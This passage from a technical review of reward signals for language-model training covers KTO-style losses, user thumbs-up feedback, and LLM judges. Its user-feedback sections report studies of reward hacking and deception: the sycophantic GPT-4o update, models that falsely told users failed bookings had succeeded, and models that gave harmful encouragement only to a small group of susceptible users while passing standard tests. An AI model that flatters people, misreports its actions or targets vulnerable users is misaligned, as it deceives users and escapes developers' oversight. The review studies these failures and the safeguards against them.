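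In the 2025 version of their paper, Jung and colleagues compared BCO, KTO and DPO on four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On two preference datasets, BCO did about as well as DPO, and KTO usually did worse. They then used the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, counting a 4 as an approval and anything lower as a disapproval. BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat DPO only on the smaller ones.

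The HelpSteer2 test is more informative about approvals, because people had rated each answer instead of choosing between two. But it included only prompts whose answers had different ratings, and all the methods used the same hyperparameters, which may have put KTO at a disadvantage. BCO's success also conflicts with the KTO experiment in which taking a logarithm made the results much worse. Because the learning rates were not tuned separately for each loss, it is unclear which is better.

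In another test, Jung and colleagues let approval rates vary between prompts. They took one model's answers at a time from UltraFeedback and approved only those with the top score for helpfulness. For GPT-3.5's answers, approvals were about as common as disapprovals on conversational prompts but much rarer on factual questions. The table shows how often a small model, StableLM-2-1.6B, beat GPT-3.5's answers after training.

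| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Classification loss with a baseline of 0 | 12.2% |
| With BCO's baseline | 13.8% |
| With prompt weighting | 14.8% |
| With both | 16.2% |

Prompt weighting also helped on answers from two other models, while KTO did not improve StableLM on either dataset. These results are the most direct evidence that differences between prompts matter, although GPT-4, not users, supplied the scores.

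Richemond and colleagues found that DRO beat KTO in 63.4% of comparisons with a 770-million-parameter model and in 57.5% with a 3-billion-parameter model. They tried three regularisation strengths for KTO and chose the best. However, DRO used the full scores in UltraFeedback, while KTO used only whether each score was above the batch's average. Because DRO had more information, the result doesn't isolate the effect of its baseline.

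In a further experiment, replacing DRO's learned values with a single value for each batch lowered its win rate against the starting model from 76.6% to 72.1%. In the main experiment with the same size of model, DRO's win rate was 78.9% and KTO's was 67.5%. A baseline for each prompt seems useful, but it probably explains less than half of DRO's lead over KTO.

Software tests can provide approvals without comparisons. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) approve a program if it passes its tests. Ordinary KTO would penalise all of a program that fails because of one faulty function. Their version also tests each function separately and penalises only the faulty ones. It improved on both KTO and DPO, with relative gains over KTO of 8–12% for the Qwen models on two difficult benchmarks. The smallest model originally solved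 only about 5% of the problems, so the absolute improvement was small. The researchers also kept at most one passing and one failing attempt at each problem, which again removed most of the variation in approval rates.

### Whether prospect theory explains the results

Prospect theory inspired KTO's form, but there is little evidence that it explains KTO's performance. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that successful training objectives work partly because they reflect human biases. They define a broad class of "human-aware losses", which includes DPO and PPO, and compare these two with two methods outside the class. The human-aware methods did at least as well at every model size, though the difference was significant only for models of 13 billion parameters or more.

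The definition is too broad for this result to support prospect theory specifically. It requires a value that never falls as an answer's implied reward rises relative to some reference point, but it doesn't require loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity to losses. The four methods also differ in many other ways, so something other than human-awareness may have made two of them better.

KTO's weights also differ from those in human loss aversion. The median person in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments gave losses 2.25 times as much weight as gains. The closest setting in the KTO experiments gave approvals half the weight of disapprovals, and it lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard from 52.6 to 30.5. Equal weights worked best on UltraFeedback, and slightly more weight on approvals worked best on the older datasets.

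The best evidence for prospect theory is that the logistic function outperformed both its logarithm and a straight line. Like the slope of prospect theory's function, the logistic function's slope falls with distance from the reference point in both directions. But as a gain grows from 1 to 100 units, the slope of the median person's function falls by only 42%, while the slope of KTO's function, with $\beta$ at 0.1, falls by more than 99.9%. Answers far from the reference point therefore have almost no effect on KTO's training, whereas people in the gambling experiments remained sensitive to large gains and losses.

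A simpler explanation is that limiting the push on extreme examples makes training more stable. The straight-line version of KTO keeps lowering the probability of disapproved answers however improbable they become, and its score on BIG-Bench Hard collapsed to 6.1. The simplified PPO matched DPO on most models without using any function from prospect theory. It does limit the push, which stops once a token's probability has quadrupled or fallen to a quarter of its original value.

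Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that people almost certainly don't value text the way they value monetary gambles. Researchers could test the psychological explanation by measuring how people's judgements of text depend on what they expected, then checking whether a loss with that shape trains better models than other losses that also limit extreme updates.

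## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down from users of deployed assistants

Unlike paid annotators, who have instructions and judge every answer in their batch, users of a deployed assistant get no instructions and rarely press the feedback button. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant received a "Love" reaction. A developer who trains on this feedback therefore needs to know what it measures and whose opinions it reflects.

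### What a click measures

Users may give a thumbs-up because the answer was good, but also because it agreed with them, it was better than they expected, or they were in a good mood. Someone who asks whether their business plan is sound may give a thumbs-down to accurate criticism and a thumbs-up to empty praise.

Meta's researchers looked through the messages to which users had given a "love" reaction. Most were encouraging, seemed to end the conversation warmly, or gave facts that the user apparently believed. The reward model trained on these reactions distinguished poorly between true and false answers, so the researchers expected it to improve only tone and style.

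A thumbs-down is probably a clearer signal than a thumbs-up. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But some users give one when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request.

### A worse model with a higher approval rate

Suppose two models each have 10,000 conversations, and 5% of each model's dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. Model B satisfies fewer people than model A, but it is more effusive, so its satisfied users are three times as likely as model A's to click thumbs-up.

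| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 80 (1% of them) | 210 (3% of them) |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Thumbs-down | 100 (5% of them) | 150 (5% of them) |
| Approval rate among clicks | 44% | 58% |

Model B has the higher approval rate although it leaves 1,000 more people dissatisfied. If $q$ is the share of users who are satisfied, $a$ the approval rate, and $r_+$ and $r_-$ the shares of satisfied and dissatisfied users who click, then

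$$\frac{a}{1-a} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{r_+}{r_-}.$$

Collecting more clicks doesn't solve the problem, because the same counts can result from different combinations of quality and willingness to click. Model A would also get 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down if it satisfied only half its users, and 1.6% of the satisfied users and 2% of the dissatisfied users clicked.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) proposes a method that sorts conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic, and weights the topics by their share of all conversations instead of their share of clicks. The method also needs prior assumptions about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. In tests on simulated clicks, with GPT-4's scores standing in for true quality, the plain approval rate was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points and the corrected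 estimate by 4 to 13. Versions without informative assumptions about response rates were still wrong by 22 to 33 points.

The result therefore depends mostly on the assumptions. Morandi and Viswanathan say that a developer can get the necessary figures, such as the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up, from the feedback channel itself. This seems doubtful, because those counts also depend on quality. Model A gets 1.25 times as many thumbs-down as thumbs-up, but its dissatisfied users are five times as likely to click as its satisfied users. A survey of randomly chosen users would be a better source, if most of them answered.

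Meta instead labelled every message without a Love reaction as a 0. The reward model then predicts the share of all messages that get a Love reaction, which in the example would be 0.8% for model A and 2.1% for model B. A policy can raise this share by satisfying more people or by making satisfied people more likely to click.

### Star ratings at eBay

An early attempt to learn from users' ratings failed. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used 148,000 ratings that eBay users had given, on a five-star scale, to product titles translated from English into Spanish. Three bilingual experts re-rated 1,000 of the titles, and their average ratings did not correlate with the users' (−0.05). The experts also agreed poorly with one another, so even careful users could not have matched their ratings closely.

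The more informative results come from training, where the researchers first used the ratings as rewards and then used the rated translations as training examples. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference translations.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.4 |
| Users' ratings as rewards | 28.2 |
| Randomised ratings as rewards | 28.2 |
| All rated translations as examples | 34.5 |
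| Only translations with five stars | 34.4 |
| Random selection of the same size | 34.2 |

Training on the translations helped a great deal, but choosing those that users had rated five stars was not significantly better than choosing at random. The starting model had never seen product titles, so it probably benefited just from seeing some. Users may also have been rating the product, its picture or the whole purchase rather than the translation.

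Kreutzer and colleagues got better results from a signal that users gave while shopping. When someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, training rewarded title words that matched the search. For example, a user who searched for a bicycle "candado" (lock) clicked on a title that called it a "cerradura", and the reward favoured "candado". Compared with using the same titles as plain examples, this raised a measure of agreement with users' search terms from 63.2 to 68.1, but BLEU only from 34.4 to 34.5.

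### Love reactions at Meta

Meta's reward model predicted clicks well. Across ten versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests. The lack of paired answers doesn't seem to have been a serious obstacle either. In a side experiment on public preference data, training on single labelled answers instead of pairs reduced accuracy at picking the preferred answer by only 3%.

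The difficulties came when the researchers trained a policy to earn Loves. They made three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, weighting helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in each but varying the weight on predicted Loves. Users then sent at least a million prompts to each version.

| Weight on Loves | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages containing "bye" |
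|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is a rise from about 1,000 to 1,280 Loves per million messages. Reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the main visible change was a more cheerful tone.

The goodbyes came from the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a Love because people often react at the end of a conversation. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on Loves also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without Loves.

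It is unclear whether users were better off, since the live test measured the same reaction that the model was trained to increase. The researchers had chosen Loves partly because they correlated with retention. Users whose share of Loves on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But this correlation across users doesn't show that getting more Loves from the same person makes them stay.

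### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. OpenAI describes no test that removed only the thumbs signal, so its account supports calling the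 clicks a contributing cause but not the whole cause.

The tests before release had mostly looked good, but they did not include one for sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable figures and released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

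The user trial was a weak check for flattery because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. If users tend to give flattering responses a thumbs-up, a model that learned to flatter from those ratings will also score better in a trial that counts them.

### Simulated users who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what behaviour training on user feedback could produce. They used language models to simulate users and give approvals, and repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the results with KTO. The simulated users approved of some bad behaviour, such as encouraging drug use or falsely reporting that a booking had succeeded.

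The model learned this behaviour within a few rounds, although it had started with ordinary safety training. For example, when a booking tool failed, the model told users that their ticket was booked. The users couldn't see the error, so they gave a thumbs-up. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

In a further test, only some users of a therapy chatbot approved of harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions. It gave them harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice.

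Even a small group of susceptible users can affect training. Suppose 2% of users always approve of harmful encouragement, the rest approve of it 10% of the time, and everyone approves of sensible advice 70% of the time. Giving everyone harmful encouragement would lower the approval rate from 70% to 11.8%. Giving it only to the susceptible users would raise the rate to 70.6%, so training favours treating the two groups differently if the model can tell them apart. A developer watching the overall rate would barely notice the change.

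These experiments show that the training method can find and exploit a small group of users. They don't show how often real users would reward such behaviour, because the researchers designed both the users and their reactions. The researchers concede that one setting is unrealistic because users who take up a harmful habit enjoy it at once and then rate the chatbot more highly. But the result for the 2% requires only that a few users reward the chatbot for such behaviour and that their messages distinguish them from other users.

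### Approval of potentially disempowering conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines real users' conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that depend on their values. For example, the assistant might confirm that a user's family is conspiring against them, declare a partner "toxic", or write all of a user's messages to a romantic interest. The researchers call this disempowerment potential because they usually can't tell from a transcript whether harm followed.

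A language model classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion had a higher approval rate than the average conversation, and this was consistent across subjects.

Results differed when the transcript contained signs that the harm had actually happened.

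| Sign in the conversation | Approval compared with average |
|---|---|
| User adopted a false belief | Higher |
| User made a value judgement that wasn't their own | Much lower |
| User acted against their own values | Much lower |

This is probably because people who had acted against their values often said so, for instance when they immediately regretted sending a message the assistant had written. People who had adopted a false belief mostly still held it, so they had no reason to complain.

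The comparison can't establish that users prefer disempowering answers. Each click applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. People seeking reassurance may also be more likely to click when pleased than people fixing code. Severe cases are also rare, and the most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of a separate random sample of 1.5 million conversations.

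A bias in users' raw approval does not automatically carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Picking by reward barely changed how often the chosen answer was disempowering, so the reward model did not reproduce the bias in users' clicks, but it didn't counteract the problem either.

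### Satisfaction in what users write next

Some user signals have produced better models. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used what people wrote after an answer, such as a correction or thanks, instead of button clicks. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, 82% expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

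To get more positive examples, the researchers also counted engaged follow-up questions as a sign of satisfaction. A language model sorted the messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and the researchers dropped most of the neutral ones. They then trained reward models with an ordinal loss on the remaining 186,000 labelled answers.

The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 86.0 on the RewardBench benchmark, below most comparison-trained models, which scored up to 95.1. But it beat them on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer often has the more attractive style, scoring 69.7 against 62.8 for the best of the others. Users who correct a polished but wrong answer may provide information that quick comparisons don't capture.

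Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train a policy. They had it pick the best and worst of eight fresh answers to each prompt, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on those pairs. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM picked the pairs. WildReward was built on a newer language model than ArmoRM, so its data may not explain the whole difference.

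The researchers also found that WildReward was better than other reward models at telling satisfied users from dissatisfied ones across different prompts. But the researchers made the test labels in much the same way as the training labels. WildReward had no such advantage in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test, described earlier, which used people's helpfulness ratings.

Users sometimes complained when a model had rightly refused a request. The researchers corrected 572 of these labels, about 0.3% of the total, with a surprisingly large effect. The smaller model preferred a refusal to a harmful answer 90.4% of the time with the correction and only 28.5% without it. On harmless requests, however, it preferred the helpful answer to a refusal 72.0% of the time with the correction and 97.0% without it, a drop the paper doesn't discuss.

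Other signals come from what people do with an output. In their 2020 review, Kreutzer and colleagues suggest treating a user's corrections as a negative signal and copying or sharing an unchanged output as a positive one. Coding tools suit this approach, and Cursor's frequent retraining on programmers' responses, described earlier, is one example. Accepting an edit should reveal more about its quality than a thumbs-up does, because the programmer has to work with the result, but people may accept code before they discover a bug.

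### How well the safeguards work

The simplest safeguard is to limit the weight on user approval, and Meta's results suggest that this helps. At a weight of 0.1, the researchers saw no repetitive goodbyes and only a small loss of helpfulness, but messages containing "bye" still nearly tripled. The right limit also depends on the other rewards, as OpenAI learned when several changes together weakened its primary signal. Meta's researchers suggest optimising for Loves only among answers that already score high on helpfulness, which they left for future work. This should be safer than limiting the weight, because no number of Loves could make up for an unhelpful answer.

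Developers can also measure satisfaction after a delay. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking people a week later should catch advice they came to regret. It would be less likely to catch false beliefs, which people in the Claude study mostly kept. Retention is a poor substitute because people also return to an assistant they have become dependent on. Meta's researchers add that such distant outcomes are hard for a reward model to predict.

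A separate sycophancy test would have been valuable in April 2025, when ordinary users could easily see the fault within days. OpenAI has since said that it will include such tests in its release checks and let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good. Subtler faults are harder to catch. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity on their manipulative models, which often scored about the same as before training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared. Adding safety data to the training improved the scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. A useful test therefore has to include conversations like those in training, especially with people who seem vulnerable.

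Developers can filter conversations or the people who rate them. Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking task, though, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch. Meta tried to filter out negative feedback on proper refusals, but this helped only marginally.

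Removing unreliable raters is harder with users than with paid annotators, because most users give too little feedback to assess. At Meta's rate, someone would receive about 1,000 messages for every Love they gave. A strict filter would also reduce variety, which seems to be one of the main strengths of user data. When Peng and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, those drawn from ten times as many people consistently produced better reward models.

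## Numeric scores given by language models

Developers can use a language model, called a judge, to score answers in place of human raters. They give the judge the prompt, the answer and a scale, then use its score as the reward or as a label for training a smaller reward model.

### From digits to rewards

When a language model judge rates an answer from 1 to 5, it assigns a probability to each digit before it writes one. There are several ways to turn these probabilities into a score.

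| | Chance of a 3 | Chance of a 4 | Chance of a 5 | Most probable digit | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4 | 4.2 |
| Answer B | 35% | 60% | 5% | 4 | 3.7 |

Taking the most probable digit gives a tie. The expected value, which weights each digit by its probability, puts A half a point ahead. A developer can also sample a digit from the probabilities. With one sample per answer, A would score higher 49.5% of the time, B would score higher 9.5% of the time, and the two would tie 41% of the time. The mean of many samples approaches the expected value, so a developer can estimate it even when a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities. With ten samples, the mean for answer A has a standard error of 0.19.

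In group-based training such as GRPO, if every answer in a group gets the same score, each reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Expected values almost always differ, which restores a signal, but the signal may be poor. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns a meaningless gap of 0.01 into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for a gap of 2.

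Most of the small gaps between expected values seem to be informative. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four judges and found that the expected value beat the most probable digit in 92 of 120 cases. When Llama-3.1-8B scored RewardBench answers from 1 to 9, its accuracy was 72.2% with the most probable digit and 79.3% with the expected value. The most probable digits tied on 35% of pairs, and the expected value ranked 69% of those pairs correctly. On a 99-point scale, the most probable scores still tied on 24% of pairs, and for GPT-4o the larger scale raised the tie rate from 17% to 20%.

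Asking the judges to reason before scoring usually made the expected value less accurate. The reasoning commits the judge to one line of argument, which concentrates the probability on fewer digits. The judges were models from 2024, but Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that using the whole distribution usually beat using a single digit. The best range of scores varied by judge and dataset. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) supports averaging repeated scores when probabilities are unavailable, since their mean correlated better with human judgements than a single most probable score did.

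Rubric checks replace the digit with a series of yes-or-no questions. In the earlier example with weights of 3, 2 and 1, an answer that meets only the first criterion scores 3/6, and so does one that meets only the other two. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes judges that return the probability that an answer meets each criterion. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the answer that scored 0.67 on yes-or-no checks would score 0.72. Unlike a comparison of two answers, the individual checks also show which criteria an answer failed.

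### AI judges as raters

Two studies from August 2026 apply the methods used for human raters to AI judges. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models from four providers mark 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's ENEM exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the models also marked 1,400 English essays. Each judge scored every essay three times, and Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and most of the analysis in advance.

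The judges differed widely in severity. On the Portuguese essays, their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human scores (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 below (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation does not depend on how high the scores are overall. On the English essays, two trained people differed by about 1% of the scale on average, while the most severe and most lenient judges differed by 15–33% of the scale.

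A judge's constant severity does little harm when that judge scores every answer. Disagreement between judges about which essays are better is more serious for training, and it accounted for 14% of the variance in scores, nearly as much as severity (17%). Using 100 human-scored essays to correct each judge's average error reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160. Some of the remaining error comes from the human scores, which were taken from essay-correction websites and contain mistakes.

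Severity also changed whenever Sunkavalli replaced a model with a newer version.

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

A developer who pooled scores from Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 would therefore give answers different rewards depending on when they were scored. A fixed cut-off for acceptance would also become much stricter when the version changed. Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions would have detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. Agreement with people also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected only severity to change.

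The evidence on halo is less clear. The planned analysis suggested slightly more halo in the judges than in trained people, but the two groups had scored different essays on different criteria. When judges and people scored the same traits of the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the higher of the two human raters. Sunkavalli added this second comparison after seeing the first result and regards the question as unresolved. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved halo among six cheaper judges, but required five calls per essay.

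The other study, *Rating the Raters*, placed nine AI models on a Rasch scale already fitted to human ratings of hate speech. The models answered ten questions about each of 70 social media comments, which had each been rated by more than 200 people. All nine models flagged hateful features more readily than the median person. They are lenient raters in the sense used here, because they give the same comment higher scores, though a content moderator would call them strict. Across a wider set of 33 models, more capable models tended to flag less readily (a correlation of 0.52).

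The median person is only a reference point, so this doesn't show that the models were wrong. Some of the other differences are harder to defend. Reversing the order of the questions made the four least capable models significantly less ready to flag comments. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity would predict, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. A single offset for each judge can't correct these differences between groups, and a reward model trained on such scores could learn to treat the groups differently.

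### Scoring one answer or comparing two

The main argument for asking a judge to compare answers instead of scoring them is that its scores cluster on a few values. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. Picking the highest-scoring answer gained only 21% of what perfect selection would have gained over random choice. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, so GPT-5 was better at measuring differences between prompts than at ranking answers to the same prompt.

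On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare the answers directly instead of scoring them reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible gain from 21% to 61%. Some of these pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which makes both methods look better. But where GPT-5's scores tied and the reference scores differed, its comparisons were right more than three-quarters of the time, so it could often detect differences that didn't show up in its scores. GPT-5.2 achieved 69% of the possible gain from scores alone on a smaller sample, so not every model has this problem.

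A more capable judge can give less accurate scores. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two judges assessed descriptions of a simulated spacecraft landing. The stronger judge ranked them more accurately than the weaker one but scored them less accurately, because its scores clustered at 0 and 9. About half the pairs it scored were ties, compared with 2.7% when it ranked them.

Comparisons have their own problems, including bias from the order in which the answers appear. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs shown in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. The most biased judge, Qwen 3 8B, picked one position 69% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro picked each almost exactly half the time. DeepSeek V3.2, a recent model, still favoured one position 59% of the time. Averaging over both orders removes the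 bias but requires judging each pair twice.

Order can still affect scores when answers are scored separately, because a rubric lists its score descriptions in some order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that some judges favoured the first description and others the last. Reordering the descriptions changed which answer scored highest for 15–41% of prompts. For the judges that benefited from averaging scores over random orders, using three orders gave about two-thirds of the benefit of using ten.

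Direct comparison may also amplify a judge's superficial preferences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the losing one to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. Four open-weight judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when they compared the answers directly, but only 9% of the time when they scored them separately.

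This could just mean that coarse scores rarely change. When two answers followed their formatting instructions equally well, the judges' scores tied 85–93% of the time. A tie is correct here, but it would be a weakness if one answer were slightly better. Tripathi and colleagues also paired an answer that followed every instruction with an assertive one that broke some. Scores still identified the better answer about as often as before, while comparisons became much less accurate. That is good evidence for scoring when the criterion is definite. The effect of length may have shrunk since then, because Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts in comparisons. They didn't test assertiveness or flattery.

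Scoring also takes fewer judgments than comparing pairs. A group of 8 answers needs 8 scores, but comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if each pair is judged in both orders. In a test by Landesberg that accounted for these extra judgments, comparing all pairs among four answers did worse than scoring them. Comparisons can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and no set of rewards can reproduce that.

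Comparing each answer with one fixed reference answer takes less compute. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained the same models with three different rewards, including this one. The table gives average scores on five chat and writing benchmarks.

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
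| None (starting model) | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| Win or loss against a reference answer | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| Score from 1 to 10, with a rubric for each prompt | 40.1 | 67.1 |

The plain score was the worst reward, but scoring with a rubric written for the prompt worked as well as comparing. This suggests that vague criteria cause much of the trouble with AI scores. GPT-4o both wrote the reference answers and judged the benchmarks, which may have helped the models trained on comparisons.

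Developers can also train a judge on comparisons and then use it to score single answers. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) reports that adding comparisons built from the original training items improved a small judge's scoring of single answers by 2.5 points on a measure of classification accuracy.

### Scoring a group together

A developer can show the judge a whole group of answers and ask for a score for each, which lets the judge compare the answers and takes only one call per group. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to work this way. The model reads a principle, a prompt and several answers, then writes its reasoning, a score for each answer and a ranking. Training penalised the model more heavily for putting two answers in the wrong order when their true scores were far apart.

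*AffectOmni* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used joint scoring to train a model that answers questions about people's emotions in videos. When the judge scored answers separately, over 73% of the scores fell between 9 and 10. Scoring four answers together nearly tripled the relative spread within a group, from 0.049 to 0.138, and accuracy on the main benchmark rose from 69.8% to 71.9%.

The gain in accuracy is weak evidence for joint scoring. The lower figure equals the paper's result for a model trained without one of its two judge-based rewards, so the added reward may explain the improvement. The wider spread proves little by itself, because the judge was told to differentiate between the answers and could do so by exaggerating trivial differences.

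Wang, Zhang and Choi ran a cleaner test, in which judges scored two answers either separately or together. When scores were expected values and the judge wrote no reasoning, seeing both answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy on MT-Bench from 83.2% to 86.8% but barely changed it on RewardBench (88.0% to 87.6%). Llama-3.1-8B was slightly less accurate on both datasets when it scored the answers together. Joint scoring may therefore help mainly when the judge is capable enough to use the extra context.

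Joint scores also depend on the other answers in the group. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 models rank three answers, and replacing one answer reversed the order of the other two in 7–17% of cases. The order of presentation still matters, as in the RewardAnything-8B results described earlier. An answer scored 9 in a weak group may be worse than one scored 7 in a strong group, so joint scores are a poor basis for selecting answers across prompts.

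### Whether a consistent judge is a better judge

AI judges, like human ones, can give consistent scores that are not valid. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama-3-8B repeated its scores exactly 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3%, but Llama's scores agreed less well with people's than Qwen's did. Norman and colleagues found that two of the judges they tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test–retest reliability above 0.95 despite strongly favouring one position.

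Repeating a score removes only the part of the error that varies between repetitions. In the essay study, that part was 8% of the variance, and much of it came from the random sampling of digits. Nine of the 12 judges were already dependable by Sunkavalli's standard after one score. But on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge's scores were further from a trained rater's scores than a second trained rater's were.

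Random errors in a language model's scores tend to average out over many answers, as they do in human ratings, but systematic errors don't. If a judge reliably overrates confident answers, every update pushes the policy towards confident answers, and more training makes the problem worse. A somewhat noisier judge without that bias would probably give better reward data.

Developers therefore need to test whether a judge's scores change for the right reasons. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) makes small edits to answers, only some of which change the quality the judge is supposed to assess. Judges that were stable under irrelevant edits averaged 0.945 for stability but only 0.319 for responding to relevant edits. Only rescoring the same items would not have revealed this.

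## Turning ratings into comparisons and collecting both

Developers often have one kind of label and a training method that needs another. They may have ratings but want to use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs pairs, or have pairs and want a score for each answer. Converting labels is easy, but it loses information or adds something the raters never expressed.

### Sorting, thresholds and fitted scores

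To turn ratings into comparisons, a developer pairs answers to the same prompt and treats the higher-scored answer in each pair as the preferred one. Ties have no preferred answer, so developers usually drop them. The table shows every way to assign the strict and lenient raters from the earlier example to the two answers, with the better answer's score first.

| Rater of the better answer | Rater of the worse answer | Scores for P | Scores for Q |
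|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 3 and 1 | 4 and 3 |
| Lenient | Lenient | 5 and 4 | 5 and 5 |
| Strict | Lenient | 3 and 4 | 4 and 5 |
| Lenient | Strict | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |

Sorting produces five correct pairs, two reversed pairs and one tie. Developers often require a minimum gap, because small differences may be noise. A minimum of 2 points would remove both reversed pairs, but also two correct ones. Q's only remaining pair has a true gap of 1, but it passes because raters who differ in severity scored it 5 and 3. Sorting also discards preference strength and prompt offsets, as plain comparisons do.

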